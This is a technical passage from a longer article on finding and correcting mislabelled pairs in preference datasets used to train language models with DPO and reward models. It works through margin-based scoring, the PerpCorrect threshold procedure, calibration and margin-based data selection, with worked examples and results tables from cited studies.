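A ratio to the previous round reflects only what the latest round changed, while a ratio to the base model reflects all the training since the base model. A more distant reference therefore helps only if the earlier stages taught the model something useful about preferences. In another of the paper's experiments, which used a different set of Mistral models, the earlier stages only partly did this.

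| Scoring model and reference | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO over SFT | 92.2 | 60.5 | 82.4 | 73.8 | 77.2 |
| DPO over base | 89.9 | 65.6 | 62.8 | 71.9 | 71.9 |
| SFT over base | 79.6 | 65.6 | 52.8 | 70.0 | 67.0 |
| DPO over SFT, with added instructions | 93.9 | 56.8 | 91.0 | 88.0 | 82.6 |

(Two of the published overall scores, 71.9 and 82.6, differ slightly from the average of their four categories.)

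On safety, the SFT-over-base ratio performed close to chance. Replacing the SFT reference with the base model adds that ratio to the score. This change lowered safety accuracy from 82.4% to 62.8% but raised hard chat accuracy by five points. *Dr. SoW* recommends a base or SFT model as the reference, and these results suggest trying both. A reference that has learned preferences usually removes useful signal, but it can help cancel a bias that both models share.

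The best-known result, a RewardBench score of 82.6, came from more than a ratio of two models. A third language model sorted each prompt into a category, and most categories had their own instructions and examples. The plain ratio scored 77.2, below the 80.4 of the best trained reward model in the same class. Some of the gain from the added instructions may come from fitting the benchmark, because the researchers compared different wordings on RewardBench.

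These figures are now mainly of historical interest because the models date from 2023 and 2024 and RewardBench has a harder successor. Verhoeven and colleagues cite the successor's finding that reward models scored markedly lower when the test excluded prompts similar to common training data.

A fairly accurate scoring model can still be poor at detecting label errors. Suppose 10% of labels are flipped, and we flag every label that disagrees with a scoring model that is 77% accurate. If the model is equally accurate on all pairs, we would flag 7.7 flipped labels and 20.7 correct ones in every 100 pairs, a precision of 27%. At 90% accuracy, about the level of the strongest explicit reward model in the same comparison, precision would be 50%.

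*Dr. SoW* also advises taking both models from the same family. Unrelated models differ in many ways besides alignment, and a benchmark score cannot separate the effect of alignment from the effects of the other differences. If the reference is an SFT model, the scoring model should ideally be that same model after preference training. Benchmark scores can mislead even within a family. Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct had the highest ArenaHard score in its group but did not fit the trend, and the researchers suspect that its score came from heavier SFT rather than better alignment.

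### Implicit or explicit rewards

An explicit reward model can also do the scoring. The reward gap then replaces the margin, and no reference model is needed. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared explicit and implicit reward models by training both from three language models on three preference datasets. The explicit model did better in only 52% of experiments on held-out pairs from the same dataset, but in more than 90% on pairs from other datasets. Across five kinds of shift in the data, the implicit rewards lost 3% in accuracy on average and 7% at worst.

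A year later, Razin and colleagues found the larger difference described earlier, with explicit models leading by more than ten percentage points on held-out UltraFeedback pairs. On paraphrased or translated responses, explicit models scored 66.5% and implicit models 60.2%. When trained on maths solutions, both types ranked about 97% of held-out pairs correctly, but on maths pairs from another source, the explicit models reached 98.8% while the implicit ones fell to 51.5%. Implicit models had an advantage on maths and code after training on general chat, but it did not appear in the other direction.

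The two studies disagree about held-out pairs from the same dataset, the case that matters most for held-out scoring. They used different models and training settings, and it is unclear which explains the disagreement. Neither measured how well the scores find flipped labels. Still, explicit models were at least as accurate in most of these comparisons, so they seem the safer choice when a developer has the resources to train one, though the margin is still attractive when a DPO policy already exists.

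An implicit reward can rank responses correctly even when the scoring model cannot write good responses itself. Razin and colleagues tested this with a puzzle in which the correct response is a route that visits every point in a network once and returns to the start. Their implicit reward models ranked 99.3% of unseen pairs correctly but never produced a correct route.

This is possible because, by the formula, a model can give correct responses a reward margin of δ while raising their total probability by at most a factor of e^(δ/β). With δ = 0.4 and β = 0.1, that factor is about 55. A correct response that started with a probability of one in a billion would still almost never be generated, even though the margin would favour it. A small model can therefore be a useful scorer even if it writes poorly.

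### Practical checks on the two models

Both models should use the same tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. If the tokenizers differ, the models' total log-probabilities for a response can still be compared, but their log-probabilities can't be matched token by token, and their per-token averages are calculated over different numbers of tokens.

The prompt must also be identical for both models, including the chat template (the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's). In *Dr. SoW*, adding the sentence "You are a helpful AI assistant" to the prompt raised the overall score from 77.2 to 80.1 and reasoning accuracy from 73.8% to 87.8%. Scores computed with different prompts should therefore not go into the same ranking. A base model may not have been trained on the template's markers, so its probability for the marker that ends a response can be unreliable. The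 calculation should include that marker for both responses or for neither.

Length needs a separate check, because the margin is a sum over tokens. A simple test is to correlate the margin with the difference in length between the chosen and rejected responses. A strong correlation is a good reason to repeat the ranking with gains per token and inspect the pairs that move most. Qi and colleagues report that their method works even without length normalisation, but they were choosing pairs for training. A length effect that does little harm there could still cause many correct labels to be flagged in a search for errors.

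Scoring takes one forward pass per response through each model, or four per pair. A forward pass takes roughly a third as much compute as a training step on the same text, so scoring usually takes less compute than training the scoring model. The reference model never changes, so its scores can be stored and reused with every scoring model. For the 160,800 training pairs in HH-RLHF, this requires storing 321,600 numbers, or about 1.3 megabytes at four bytes each. The stored scores become invalid if the template changes or the software cuts off long responses at a different point.

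Numerical precision matters too, because the margin is a small difference between large numbers. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, neighbouring values around −120 are 0.5 apart, so rounding can distort a gain of one or two. Summing the log-probabilities in 32-bit precision avoids this. A final test is to use the same model as both the scoring model and the reference. Every margin should be zero, and any other result points to a mismatch in the prompts, tokens or stored scores.

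## Setting a threshold to find flipped labels

After ranking labels by how suspicious they look, a developer needs a threshold to decide how many to change. The best threshold depends on how many labels are flipped and how far apart the scores of good and flipped labels are. PerpCorrect, the 2024 procedure by Kong and colleagues, estimates both from the scores. It uses PPLDiff, the difference in log-perplexity between the chosen and rejected responses, without subtracting a reference model's value. Its threshold step also works for the reference-relative margin, with the sign reversed.

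### The PerpCorrect procedure

The scoring model starts as a copy of the model that will later train on the corrected data. The steps are:

1. Train the scoring model with DPO on about 50 trusted pairs.
2. Compute PPLDiff for every pair in the noisy dataset.
3. Fit two normal curves to the scores, one for good labels and one for flipped labels.
4. Select the pairs with the most extreme scores. Keep the labels at the low end, flip those at the high end, and train the scoring model further on these pairs and the trusted set.
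5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, selecting more pairs each time.
6. Take the round in which the two curves overlap least, and flip every label that scores above the point where they cross.

The selection grows by 2% of the dataset per round. Golden HH, a variant of HH-RLHF, has 12,066 training pairs after filtering, so the fifth round uses 8% of those pairs, or about 965. If the fitted share of flipped labels is 20%, about 772 of the selected pairs come from the low end and 193 from the high end.

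Swapping the two responses in a pair changes the sign of PPLDiff but not its size. A flipped label is a swapped pair, so if flips are random, the scores of flipped labels mirror those of good labels around zero. If the scores of good labels average −a, those of flipped labels average +a with the same spread. The fit then has only three parameters: a, the variance and the share of flipped labels. Before preference training, a is close to zero, so the procedure starts by training on trusted pairs.

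Flipping the low-scoring labels instead of the high-scoring ones would corrupt most of the dataset. One line of the paper's pseudocode contains this mistake, but the conference slides by Kong and colleagues confirm that high scores mark the suspect labels.

### Where the two curves cross

Let e be the share of flipped labels and s² the variance of each curve. The curves cross at the score x where a label is equally likely to be good or flipped:

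(1 − e) × exp(−(x + a)² / 2s²) = e × exp(−(x − a)² / 2s²).

After taking logarithms, most of the squared terms cancel, which leaves 2ax / s² = ln((1 − e) / e). The threshold is therefore

x = s² × ln((1 − e) / e) / (2a).

Any label above this point is more likely flipped than good, so flipping all of them leaves the fewest expected errors.

With a = 1, s² = 1 and e = 0.2, the threshold is ln(4) / 2, or 0.69. In a dataset of 10,000 pairs, it catches about 1,241 of the 2,000 flipped labels and also flags 362 good ones. Its precision is 77% and its recall is 62%. Flipping every flagged label leaves 759 missed errors and creates 362 new ones, so about 11% of labels are wrong. Removing the flagged pairs instead leaves 759 errors among 8,397 pairs, or about 9%, but makes the dataset smaller.

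The table repeats the calculation for other values, always with 10,000 pairs and s² = 1.

| a | True e | Threshold | Flips caught | Good labels flagged | Wrong after flipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.69 (crossing point) | 1,241 of 2,000 | 362 | 11.2% |
| 1 | 20% | 0 | 1,683 of 2,000 | 1,269 | 15.9% |
| 2 | 20% | 0.35 (crossing point) | 1,902 of 2,000 | 76 | 1.7% |
| 1 | 5% | 1.47 (crossing point) | 159 of 500 | 64 | 4.0% |
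| 1 | 5% | 0.69 (assumes 20%) | 310 of 500 | 430 | 6.2% |

Setting the threshold at zero, which means relying on the sign of the score, catches more flips but wrongly changes far more good labels. Doubling the distance between the curves helps much more than any change of threshold, and PerpCorrect's repeated training is meant to increase that distance. In the last row, the developer assumes a noise rate of 20% when the true rate is 5%, so the correction makes the dataset worse.

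### Results with injected noise

Kong and colleagues flipped between 10% and 40% of training labels at random, corrected the data with PerpCorrect and trained DPO policies on it. They compared these policies with ones trained using ordinary DPO and using cDPO and rDPO, which adjust the DPO loss for a single overall noise rate. The table gives reward accuracy on test pairs, in percent.

| Model and dataset | Method | 10% flipped | 20% | 30% | 40% |
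|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B, Golden HH | DPO | 92.5 | 82.6 | 68.5 | 53.2 |
| | cDPO | 96.0 | 90.9 | 83.2 | 65.6 |
| | rDPO | 96.7 | 95.2 | 93.9 | 90.5 |
| | PerpCorrect | 97.5 | 96.2 | 95.5 | 94.9 |
| phi-2, Golden HH | DPO | 93.2 | 85.6 | 73.1 | 55.0 |
| | cDPO | 97.2 | 92.6 | 81.1 | 66.7 |
| | rDPO | 96.5 | 95.7 | 93.3 | 84.6 |
| | PerpCorrect | 98.2 | 97.1 | 97.7 | 96.4 |
| phi-2, OASST1 | DPO | 66.9 | 62.6 | 58.4 | 52.4 |
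| | cDPO | 67.3 | 61.4 | 54.9 | 49.2 |
| | rDPO | 64.0 | 59.5 | 56.5 | 45.2 |
| | PerpCorrect | 71.3 | 69.0 | 68.3 | 68.5 |

PerpCorrect has the highest accuracy in every column, but its lead varies a lot. With Llama2-7B and 10% or 20% noise, it beats rDPO by about one point, which is six or seven of the 654 pairs in the Golden HH test set. Results varied by about as much between runs. The lead is clearer at 40% noise and on OASST1, a set of assistant conversations on which the other methods often did no better than ordinary DPO.

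The team also trained explicit reward models on Golden HH for use in reinforcement learning. As noise rose from 10% to 40%, the models' accuracy fell from 96.6% to 86.3% with ordinary training and from 96.4% to 93.2% with PerpCorrect. PerpCorrect therefore did not help at 10% noise but added about seven points at 40%, where it added nearly 42 for the Llama2-7B DPO policy. The paper defines accuracy somewhat differently for the two kinds of model, but the reward models seem to have had less to gain because random flips hurt them less.

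About 50 trusted pairs were enough. At 40% noise on Golden HH, the Llama2-7B policy reached 81.4% accuracy with 10 trusted pairs, 94.2% with 30, 95.4% with 50 and 96.0% with 200. The correction took about 12 hours on top of 12 hours of ordinary training.

These experiments suit the method well because all the injected flips were random, and the curves mirror each other under that condition. The results measure the final models, not the share of flips that the threshold caught, so they can't confirm the precision predicted from the fitted curves.

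### The same threshold on a reference-relative margin

Swapping the responses also reverses the sign of the reference-relative margin, so the mirrored fit applies to it too. Because a high margin supports the label, margins now centre on +a for good labels and −a for flipped ones. A label is suspect if its margin is below −s² × ln((1 − e) / e) / (2a), which is −0.69 in the first example.

Subtracting the reference model's score would remove much of an offset that PPLDiff keeps. Kong and colleagues computed the average PPLDiff of 14 public models that they had not themselves trained on preferences. The averages ran from −0.20 to −0.11 on HH-RLHF, but from about 0 to +0.11 on SHP, a dataset built from Reddit votes. The chosen response in SHP is on average less likely per token than the rejected one, so even good labels start out looking slightly suspect.

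The margin's scale changes during training, so a fixed threshold on raw margins flags a changing share of labels. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, divide each margin by a robust estimate of the standard deviation. On their language model, they first reduce the weight of pairs that score below −0.85. Unlike Cho and colleagues, they do not subtract the mean. In the first example, margins average +0.6, so subtracting the mean would make a margin of +0.3 negative and a label that the model supports look suspicious. It would also move the point around which the two curves mirror each other away from zero.

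How well the threshold works depends mostly on the data. Luo and colleagues simulated flips that occur only on clear-cut comparisons, where at least 97% of labellers would agree. Their method flagged 95% of the flips and 0.8% of the good labels. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with DPO on 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs, with 10% to 30% of the labels flipped at random. There, the method flagged only 30–31% of the flips and 11–13% of the other labels.

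In 10,000 pairs with 20% flipped, the threshold would flag roughly 610 flipped labels and 960 correct ones. Flipping all the flagged labels would raise the share of wrong labels from 20% to 23.5%. Luo and colleagues reduce the weight of these pairs instead, which does less harm when a flag is wrong.

Cho and colleagues, also using a DPO policy, report an AUROC of 0.731 for finding flips in a set with 20% corrupted labels, compared with 0.92 for the curves in the first example. If their scores followed two mirrored normal curves, a would be only 0.44 standard deviations, and the best threshold would catch about 250 of 2,000 flips and flag about 170 good labels. Flipping all the flagged labels would reduce the share of wrong labels only from 20% to 19.2%.

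Both methods score pairs that the policy is also training on. Memorisation brings the two curves closer together, so scoring held-out pairs may separate them better. Golden HH is probably also an easier dataset. Policies trained on it with little noise ranked well over 90% of test pairs correctly, compared with about 65% for the implicit reward models that Razin and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback.

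### Estimating the noise rate from the scores

The threshold formula requires e, which a developer rarely knows. PerpCorrect estimates e from the relative sizes of the two fitted curves. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a survey of work on classifiers, describes an equivalent method that fits two curves to the training losses, calculates each example's probability of belonging to the high-loss curve, and averages these probabilities. The survey also notes that the curves become harder to separate as training continues. One remedy is to add up each example's losses over all epochs, so that early losses still count.

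If flips are random, the mirror symmetry gives an estimate that doesn't assume normal curves. The average margin over the whole dataset is a × (1 − 2e), so

e = (1 − average margin / a) / 2.

Averaging the margin over trusted pairs that were held out of the scoring model's training gives an estimate of a. In the first example, a is 1 and the overall average is 0.6, so e = 0.2. With 50 trusted pairs, the standard error of e is about four percentage points. Checking 50 random labels by hand and counting the mistakes needs no model, but the standard error is nearly six points.

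Without trusted pairs, the scores are not enough to distinguish a dataset with 20% flipped labels from one with 80%, because the two score distributions are identical if the model has learned the opposite preference from the second dataset. Estimating the share of flipped labels from scores alone therefore requires assuming that it is below half.

In *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025) estimate the noise rate from reference-relative margins. They train a DPO policy with a loss that largely ignores labels the policy strongly contradicts. They need no trusted set, but they assume that a model with the true preferences would give flipped labels a probability close to zero. This is reasonable when nearly everyone prefers the same response. But if only 60% of labellers prefer one response, a flipped label still has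 a probability of 0.4, and the assumption fails.

Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. *Convex and Non-convex Approaches for Statistical Inference with Class-Conditional Noisy Labels* (2019) points out that noise rates in a logistic model can be identified only because of the model's assumed form. Slight departures from that form can greatly change the estimates.

An experiment in materials science shows how much the estimated share of flipped labels depends on the model. Okabe, Kishida and colleagues (2026), in *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery*, asked experts to choose between pairs of crystals by their electronic structure. About 21% of the votes collected with the training labels contradicted a standard numerical score. When the team trained a reward model on the experts' choices, they estimated that only about 5% of the labels were reversed. The experts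 shared a criterion that the numerical score did not capture but the reward model could learn. An estimated noise rate therefore includes only the labels that a given model can't explain, and excludes any consistent habit that the model learns.

The weights that a training method assigns to suspected flips are a poor estimate of how many labels are flipped. In the experiments by Cho and colleagues, the weight on the "flipped" state rose with the noise but was far above the injected rate each time. It was 26.5% of the total weight when 5% of labels had been corrupted, and 47% when 30% had been.

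### When the fitted curves are wrong

Real scores may not follow normal curves. *Unsupervised Label Noise Modeling and Loss Correction* (2019) found that a normal curve fits the losses of correctly labelled images poorly, because they pile up near zero, and used the more flexible beta distribution instead. *DivideMix* (2020) returned to normal curves, which it found separated clean from noisy examples better. With preference data, a simpler fix is to fit the curves to the margin m rather than to the DPO loss, −log σ(m). The loss can't fall below zero, so the losses of all strongly supported labels bunch together near zero. The margin has no such limit, so using it avoids this source of skew.

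The tails matter most when few labels are flipped. At a noise rate of 5%, the threshold in the table lies almost 2.5 standard deviations from the centre of the good labels' scores, and under a normal curve 0.7% of them would fall beyond it. If 2% actually did, the threshold would flag 190 good labels instead of 64, more than the 159 flips it catches. A histogram of all scores would hardly show the difference, so it is worth having people check a sample of flagged labels before flipping the rest.

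A noise rate that varies between pairs causes a different problem. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025), which trains on judgements of which preference is stronger, simulates noise that mostly affects close comparisons and calls this more realistic than uniform noise. If labellers mainly flip close pairs, the scores of flipped labels mirror those of close pairs, not those of the whole dataset. Suppose flipped labels have an average PPLDiff of +0.3 instead of +1. The threshold of 0.69 then catches about 694 of the 2,000 flips instead of 1,241, and flipping the flagged labels leaves 16.7% of all labels wrong instead of 11.2%.

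One option is to estimate a separate flip probability for each pair. The higher that probability, the less contradicting evidence it takes for the pair's label to be more likely wrong than right. Xu and colleagues build a per-pair probability into the DPO loss, whereas cDPO uses one rate for all pairs. *CleanRM* (2026) uses a few clean labels to estimate noise rates for each example, but for a reward model trained on individually rated responses rather than pairs. Because each pair usually has only one label, its flip probability has to be estimated from similar pairs, and the accuracy of the estimate depends on which pairs are treated as similar.

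Repeated training can also hide mistakes. If PerpCorrect wrongly flips a label and trains on it, the scoring model will tend to fit the new label in the next round. The curves then overlap less, even though the data have become worse. PerpCorrect uses this overlap both to choose the best round and to estimate how many errors remain, so neither the choice nor the estimate is an independent check. *DivideMix* reduces the same risk by training two networks and using each to select data for the other.

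### What calibration adds

A calibrated score can be read as a probability: among labels with a score of 0.8, about 80% are correct. For the margin, two mirrored normal curves imply

P(label is good) = σ(k × m + ln((1 − e) / e)), where k = 2a / s².

A developer can estimate k by logistic regression on held-out trusted pairs and then add the term for the noise rate. In the first example, where k is 2, a label with a slightly negative margin of −0.5 still has a probability of about 0.60 of being good.

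This also allows a stricter threshold. Someone who wants to be 90% sure before flipping a label would flag only margins below −1.79. That catches about 428 of the 2,000 flipped labels and wrongly flags only 21 good ones, a precision of 95%.

Chibane and colleagues tested calibration before error detection on 19 text and tabular datasets, using linear classifiers. They removed the labels that each detector rated least reliable and trained a new classifier on the rest. Calibration significantly lowered the new classifier's test loss for all four detectors. A few dozen calibration examples were enough to help, and the benefit levelled off in the hundreds. Clean examples worked best, but calibrating on noisy labels was not significantly worse than no calibration.

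Much of the benefit of calibration came from handling rare classes better. In a collection of text messages in which 90% were legitimate, the five labels that the uncalibrated detector ranked as most suspicious were all "spam", but three of them were correct. They ranked high because the classifier was less confident about the rare class.

Preference pairs have no rare class, because either response can be the chosen one, but some kinds of request are rare. A scoring model trained on few medical questions may give them small margins of either sign. One calibration curve for the whole dataset would not correct this, because passing every margin through the same increasing function leaves the ranking, and therefore the AUROC, unchanged. Calibration can improve the ranking only if it differs between groups of pairs or between the scoring models used for different parts of the data. None of the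 experiments described here tests this on preference data, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

Even with a perfectly calibrated score, we can't be sure whether most individual labels were flipped. Luo and colleagues prove that when flipped and unflipped labels are equally common, a detector that knows a pair's true margin d but sees only one label has an error rate of at least 1 / (1 + e^|d|), where e is now the base of natural logarithms. This minimum is 10% for a pair on which 90% of labellers would agree and 40% for one on which 60% would. Finding every flip among n pairs requires margins of at least about ln(n). For 10,000 pairs this is 9.2, so only about one labeller in 10,000 would honestly disagree. On closer pairs, an unexpected label may be a flip or a sincere minority opinion, and more labels are needed to tell which.

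## What a low score can mean besides a wrong label

A threshold flags every label with a low margin as suspect, but a correct label can also have a low margin if the two responses are almost equally good or the pair is too hard for the scoring model. Some researchers discard such pairs as noise when selecting training data, while others keep them as the most informative part of the dataset.

### How one gradient supports both views

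Both sides start from the same formula. A DPO update on one pair changes the policy in proportion to

β × σ(−m) × (gradient of log π(chosen) − gradient of log π(rejected)),

where m is the margin. The weight σ(−m), written earlier as 1 − p, is 0.12 at a margin of +2, 0.50 at 0 and 0.88 at −2, so pairs with low margins change the policy most. If their labels are right, the policy learns a lot from them. If the labels are wrong, they do the most damage.

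Suppose a share q of the labels at margin m is wrong and the pairs are otherwise alike. The wrong labels push the policy in the wrong direction with the same weight, so the average push in the right direction is σ(−m) × (1 − 2q). At a margin of −2 with 40% of labels wrong, this is 0.88 × 0.2 = 0.18, which is more than the 0.12 from entirely correct labels at +2. With 60% wrong, it is −0.18. Resolving the dispute therefore requires knowing how often low-margin labels are wrong, which the selection studies below do not measure directly.

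The argument also assumes that the margin comes from the model being trained, but most selection methods take it from another model. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) points out that a DPO policy normally starts as a copy of its reference. Its own margin is then zero on every pair, so every pair has a weight of 0.5 at the first update, regardless of its margin under another model. A pair with a low margin under that other model leads to larger updates only if the new policy's own margin on it also becomes low.

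### Keeping the smallest margins

Qi and colleagues train on the 10% of pairs with the smallest margins. They argue that, among margins of zero or more, a pair's weight is largest at zero, where the model is also least certain which response is better. They set negative margins aside as undesirable, but their ranking selects the most negative ones first. The selected pairs therefore include those whose labels the scoring model most strongly contradicts, as well as the close pairs their theory describes.

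A public Llama 3 policy scored the pairs. On each selected subset, the team trained an explicit reward model from gemma-2-2b-it and a DPO policy from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. The table gives the reward models' overall RewardBench accuracy and the policies' length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares each policy's answers with a baseline's. All figures are percentages.

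| Dataset | Model trained | Smallest 10% | Random 10% | All data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | Reward model | 70.6 | 68.8 | 70.1 |
| Skywork | Reward model | 75.9 | 71.9 | 78.1 |
| UltraFeedback | Reward model | 73.3 | 70.2 | 73.9 |
| RLHFlow | Reward model | 75.2 | 73.9 | 75.6 |
| SHP | DPO policy | 17.9 | 16.6 | 17.8 |
| Skywork | DPO policy | 20.6 | 19.6 | 18.1 |
| UltraFeedback | DPO policy | 18.4 | 17.5 | 18.4 |
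| RLHFlow | DPO policy | 19.9 | 18.6 | 18.7 |

The smallest margins beat a random subset every time. Against the full data, the result is clearer for policies than for reward models, where selection has the higher overall score only on SHP. (The paper describes the overall score as an average, but the published numbers are not plain averages of the four categories. With plain averages, selection would win on three of the four datasets.)

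Compared with training on all the Skywork data, training on the selected low-margin pairs raised the reward model's accuracy on hard chat questions from 68.9% to 77.9% but lowered its accuracy on reasoning from 83.5% to 61.4%. Training on a random subset gave 63.4% on reasoning. The low-margin pairs seem to have taught the model to separate similar chat responses without helping it check solutions.

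A test of different subset sizes suggests that the very lowest margins do include many bad labels. The reward model reached only 62.8% when trained on the lowest 5% of SHP, and adding the next 5% raised this to 70.6%. Too little data probably doesn't explain the low score, because 5% of SHP is about 19,000 pairs, three times as many as the UltraFeedback subset that gave 73.3%. However, the test didn't include a random 5% subset for comparison.

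Length also affected the selection, because long responses can produce large margins of either sign. On Skywork, the chosen responses in the selected pairs averaged 2,198 tokens, compared with 2,057 in the whole dataset. Training on the longest 10% of pairs gave a reward model with 73.0% accuracy, about one point above random selection, while selecting by margin gave a gain of four points. Length therefore explains only part of the benefit, but some of the lowest scores probably belong to long pairs with correct labels.

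### Keeping the largest margins

Deng and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from a different part of the theory. Label noise makes the preferences in a dataset look weaker than they are, so a model trained on it learns parameters that are too close to zero. Pairs with large margins are less likely to have reversed labels, and training on them moves the parameters away from zero. But if every selected pair is clear-cut, larger parameters always reduce the loss, so the parameters can grow too large. Deng and colleagues therefore recommend regularisation or early stopping.

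The team used three datasets, including TL;DR, a set of summaries of Reddit posts. For each dataset, they computed implicit margins with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model before and after DPO training on 2,000 random pairs, and external margins as reward gaps from a public Skywork reward model. They discarded extreme values, selected 2,000 pairs by each rule and trained a DPO policy on each selection. They drew the near-zero pairs at random from those with margins between −1 and 1. GPT-4 then judged the policies' answers, with the following win rates in percent.

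| Training pairs | TL;DR | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.5 | 84.3 | 82.9 |
| Largest implicit margins | 30.8 | 92.3 | 89.8 |
| Near-zero implicit margins | 43.0 | 81.3 | 77.1 |
| Most negative implicit margins | 19.8 | 32.0 | 37.0 |
| Largest external margins | 66.3 | 82.3 | 91.2 |
| Near-zero external margins | 42.0 | 76.5 | 73.3 |
| Most negative external margins | 22.0 | 69.8 | 25.8 |
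| Largest combined score | 83.3 | 90.3 | 91.7 |
| All pairs | 36.8 | 92.0 | 81.0 |

Training on pairs with near-zero implicit margins gave results only three to six points worse than training on randomly selected pairs. On TL;DR and HH-RLHF, with 400 test prompts each, a gap of three or four points could be chance. Training on the pairs with the most negative implicit margins gave results 27 to 52 points worse than random selection. A detector that groups both kinds as "low" therefore mixes mostly harmless pairs with harmful ones.

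The harm still doesn't prove that most of the negative labels are wrong. These pairs all have labels that contradict the scoring model. A policy trained only on them learns to reverse that model's preferences, so it will do badly if the scoring model is right on average, even if a fair number of the labels are correct. This may also explain why the training loss fell as fast on the most negative pairs as on the most positive ones, since the selection gives each group a consistent direction to learn.

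The 37.0% on UltraFeedback is hard to reconcile with the results of Qi and colleagues, who also trained DPO policies on the lowest signed margins from this dataset and did slightly better than random. One possible reason is that Deng and colleagues trained their scoring model on the dataset itself, so the labels it contradicts most strongly may be real errors more often than those contradicted by a public model trained on other preferences. Another is that they used a smaller share of the data, 3% instead of 10%. The poor result for the lowest 5% of SHP fits the second explanation, but neither paper tests either one.

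The gradient argument against large margins is that the policy soon stops learning from such pairs. This is less of a problem with a smaller β. If the log-ratio difference is 20, the gradient weight is 0.12 at β = 0.1 but 0.45 at β = 0.01. With the smaller value, Deng and colleagues found that an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 policy performed about as well when trained on 3,000 selected pairs as on a dataset 20 times larger. On other data, the same β sometimes caused repeated or garbled text.

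The best cut-off may also differ between datasets. *ξ-DPO* (2026) reduces the weight of pairs whose margins are already large. It sets a lower cut-off for data with small gaps and reliable rankings, where the close pairs are informative. It sets a higher one for data with large gaps, to keep more of the clear-cut pairs and compensate for weak or wrongly ordered ones. Swapping the cut-offs reduced performance on both kinds of data, sharply on the small-gap data.

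### Why implicit and external margins disagree

Deng and colleagues computed implicit margins with models of two sizes. The two sets of margins agreed closely with each other but hardly at all with external margins. Pairs with high implicit margins had external margins ranging from clearly positive to strongly negative. The pattern was similar across datasets.

Because the two model sizes agree, a small scoring model can replace a larger one. The margins could still be wrong, since both models may have learned the same mistakes.

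Both scores could still be useful even though the correlation with external margins is weak. Suppose each score has a correlation of 0.5 with the true difference in quality and their errors are independent. Their correlation with each other is then 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which would look weak on a scatter plot. But the average of the two scores, put on the same scale, would have a correlation of 0.63 with the true difference. The win rates are consistent with this, since the combined score did far better on TL;DR than either score alone.

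A disagreement between the scores also isn't enough to tell which one is wrong. Large external margins worked better than large implicit ones on TL;DR, but the reverse was true on HH-RLHF, which may have contained kinds of preference unfamiliar to the Skywork model. The two scores can also measure different things. If a dataset's labellers valued brevity and the external model was trained on the preferences of people who valued detail, a label that was correct by the dataset's standard could get a negative external margin. Results also vary between external models. Some pairs with the largest possible gap under one reward model were ambiguous under another with similar benchmark results.

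To combine the scores, Deng and colleagues turn each margin into a probability. Margins at or below a lower limit of −2 become 0, margins at or above an upper limit become 1, and those in between follow a straight line. The combined probability is

P = p₁p₂ / (p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)).

With an upper limit of 6, for example, an implicit margin of 3 gives 0.625 and an external margin of −1 gives 0.125, so P is 0.19. If both margins were 3, P would be 0.74. The rule is strict, because with these limits even a neutral margin of 0 becomes 0.25 and counts against the pair. That suits data selection, where losing good pairs is acceptable, but P should not be read as the probability that a label is correct.

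Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, combine the two scores by subtraction:

alignment potential = |external margin| − |implicit margin|.

A high value means that an outside reward model clearly distinguishes the responses but the language model does not yet. The implicit reward comes from SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model. It equals β times the average log-probability per token, so the difference in reward between two responses is a length-normalised form of the raw likelihood gap. SimPO's reward was chosen because the model had not yet been trained on preferences, so every reference-relative margin would have been zero.

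One mislabelled pair shows the reason for using absolute values. The prompt gives the plot of the film *Zulu Dawn*, asks what Zulu soldiers are called, and requests "No answer" if the plot does not say. The plot does not say, but the chosen response is "Impis", and the rejected one correctly gives no answer. The reward model that labelled the pair scored "Impis" at 11.2 and the correct response at 5.0. The language model's implicit rewards ranked the two correctly, at −8.9 for "Impis" and −3.4 for the correct response.

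Without absolute values, the difference between the margins would be 6.2 − (−5.5) = 11.7, nearly seven times the dataset's average, and the mislabeled pair would rank among the best training examples. With absolute values, the difference is 6.2 − 5.5 = 0.7, below the average of about 1.3. The team had GPT-4 judge 1,000 pairs from the top 10% under each formula. GPT-4 agreed with the labels more often on the pairs chosen with absolute values.

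This formula helps to avoid wrong labels, but it can't find them, because it takes the absolute values of the margins and so removes the signs a detector needs. Another pair in the paper has an external margin of 6.9 and an implicit margin of 6.3, both in favour of the label, and scores 0.6. The Zulu pair has almost the same score, although its two margins contradict each other.

The formula worked well for selecting training data. Huang and colleagues used it to select 40% of the data, then trained two models on that subset with SimPO. The models' length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were 2.5 and 6.2 points higher than with a random 40%. Selecting pairs with large external margins or small implicit ones also helped, but less. The paper proves that training on pairs with the largest gaps between current and target margins can more than halve the number of steps needed, but the proof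 assumes that the target rewards are correct.

### Correct labels that are too hard for the model

Gao and colleagues' Selective DPO discards low-margin pairs for another reason. They argue that many of these pairs are correctly labeled but too difficult for the model, and that training on them does harm. They define a pair's learned step as the point in training after which its margin stays above 0.4. For each of four models, the average learned step correlated at 0.92 to 0.93 with the average held-out DPO loss, so a high held-out loss mostly identifies pairs that the model learns late.

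To test whether the hardest pairs were mislabeled, the team flipped the labels of the hardest 40% in a set of about 7,000 pairs and trained a DPO policy on the result. Performance still dropped when training reached those pairs, so the team concluded that label noise was not the main cause of the drop.

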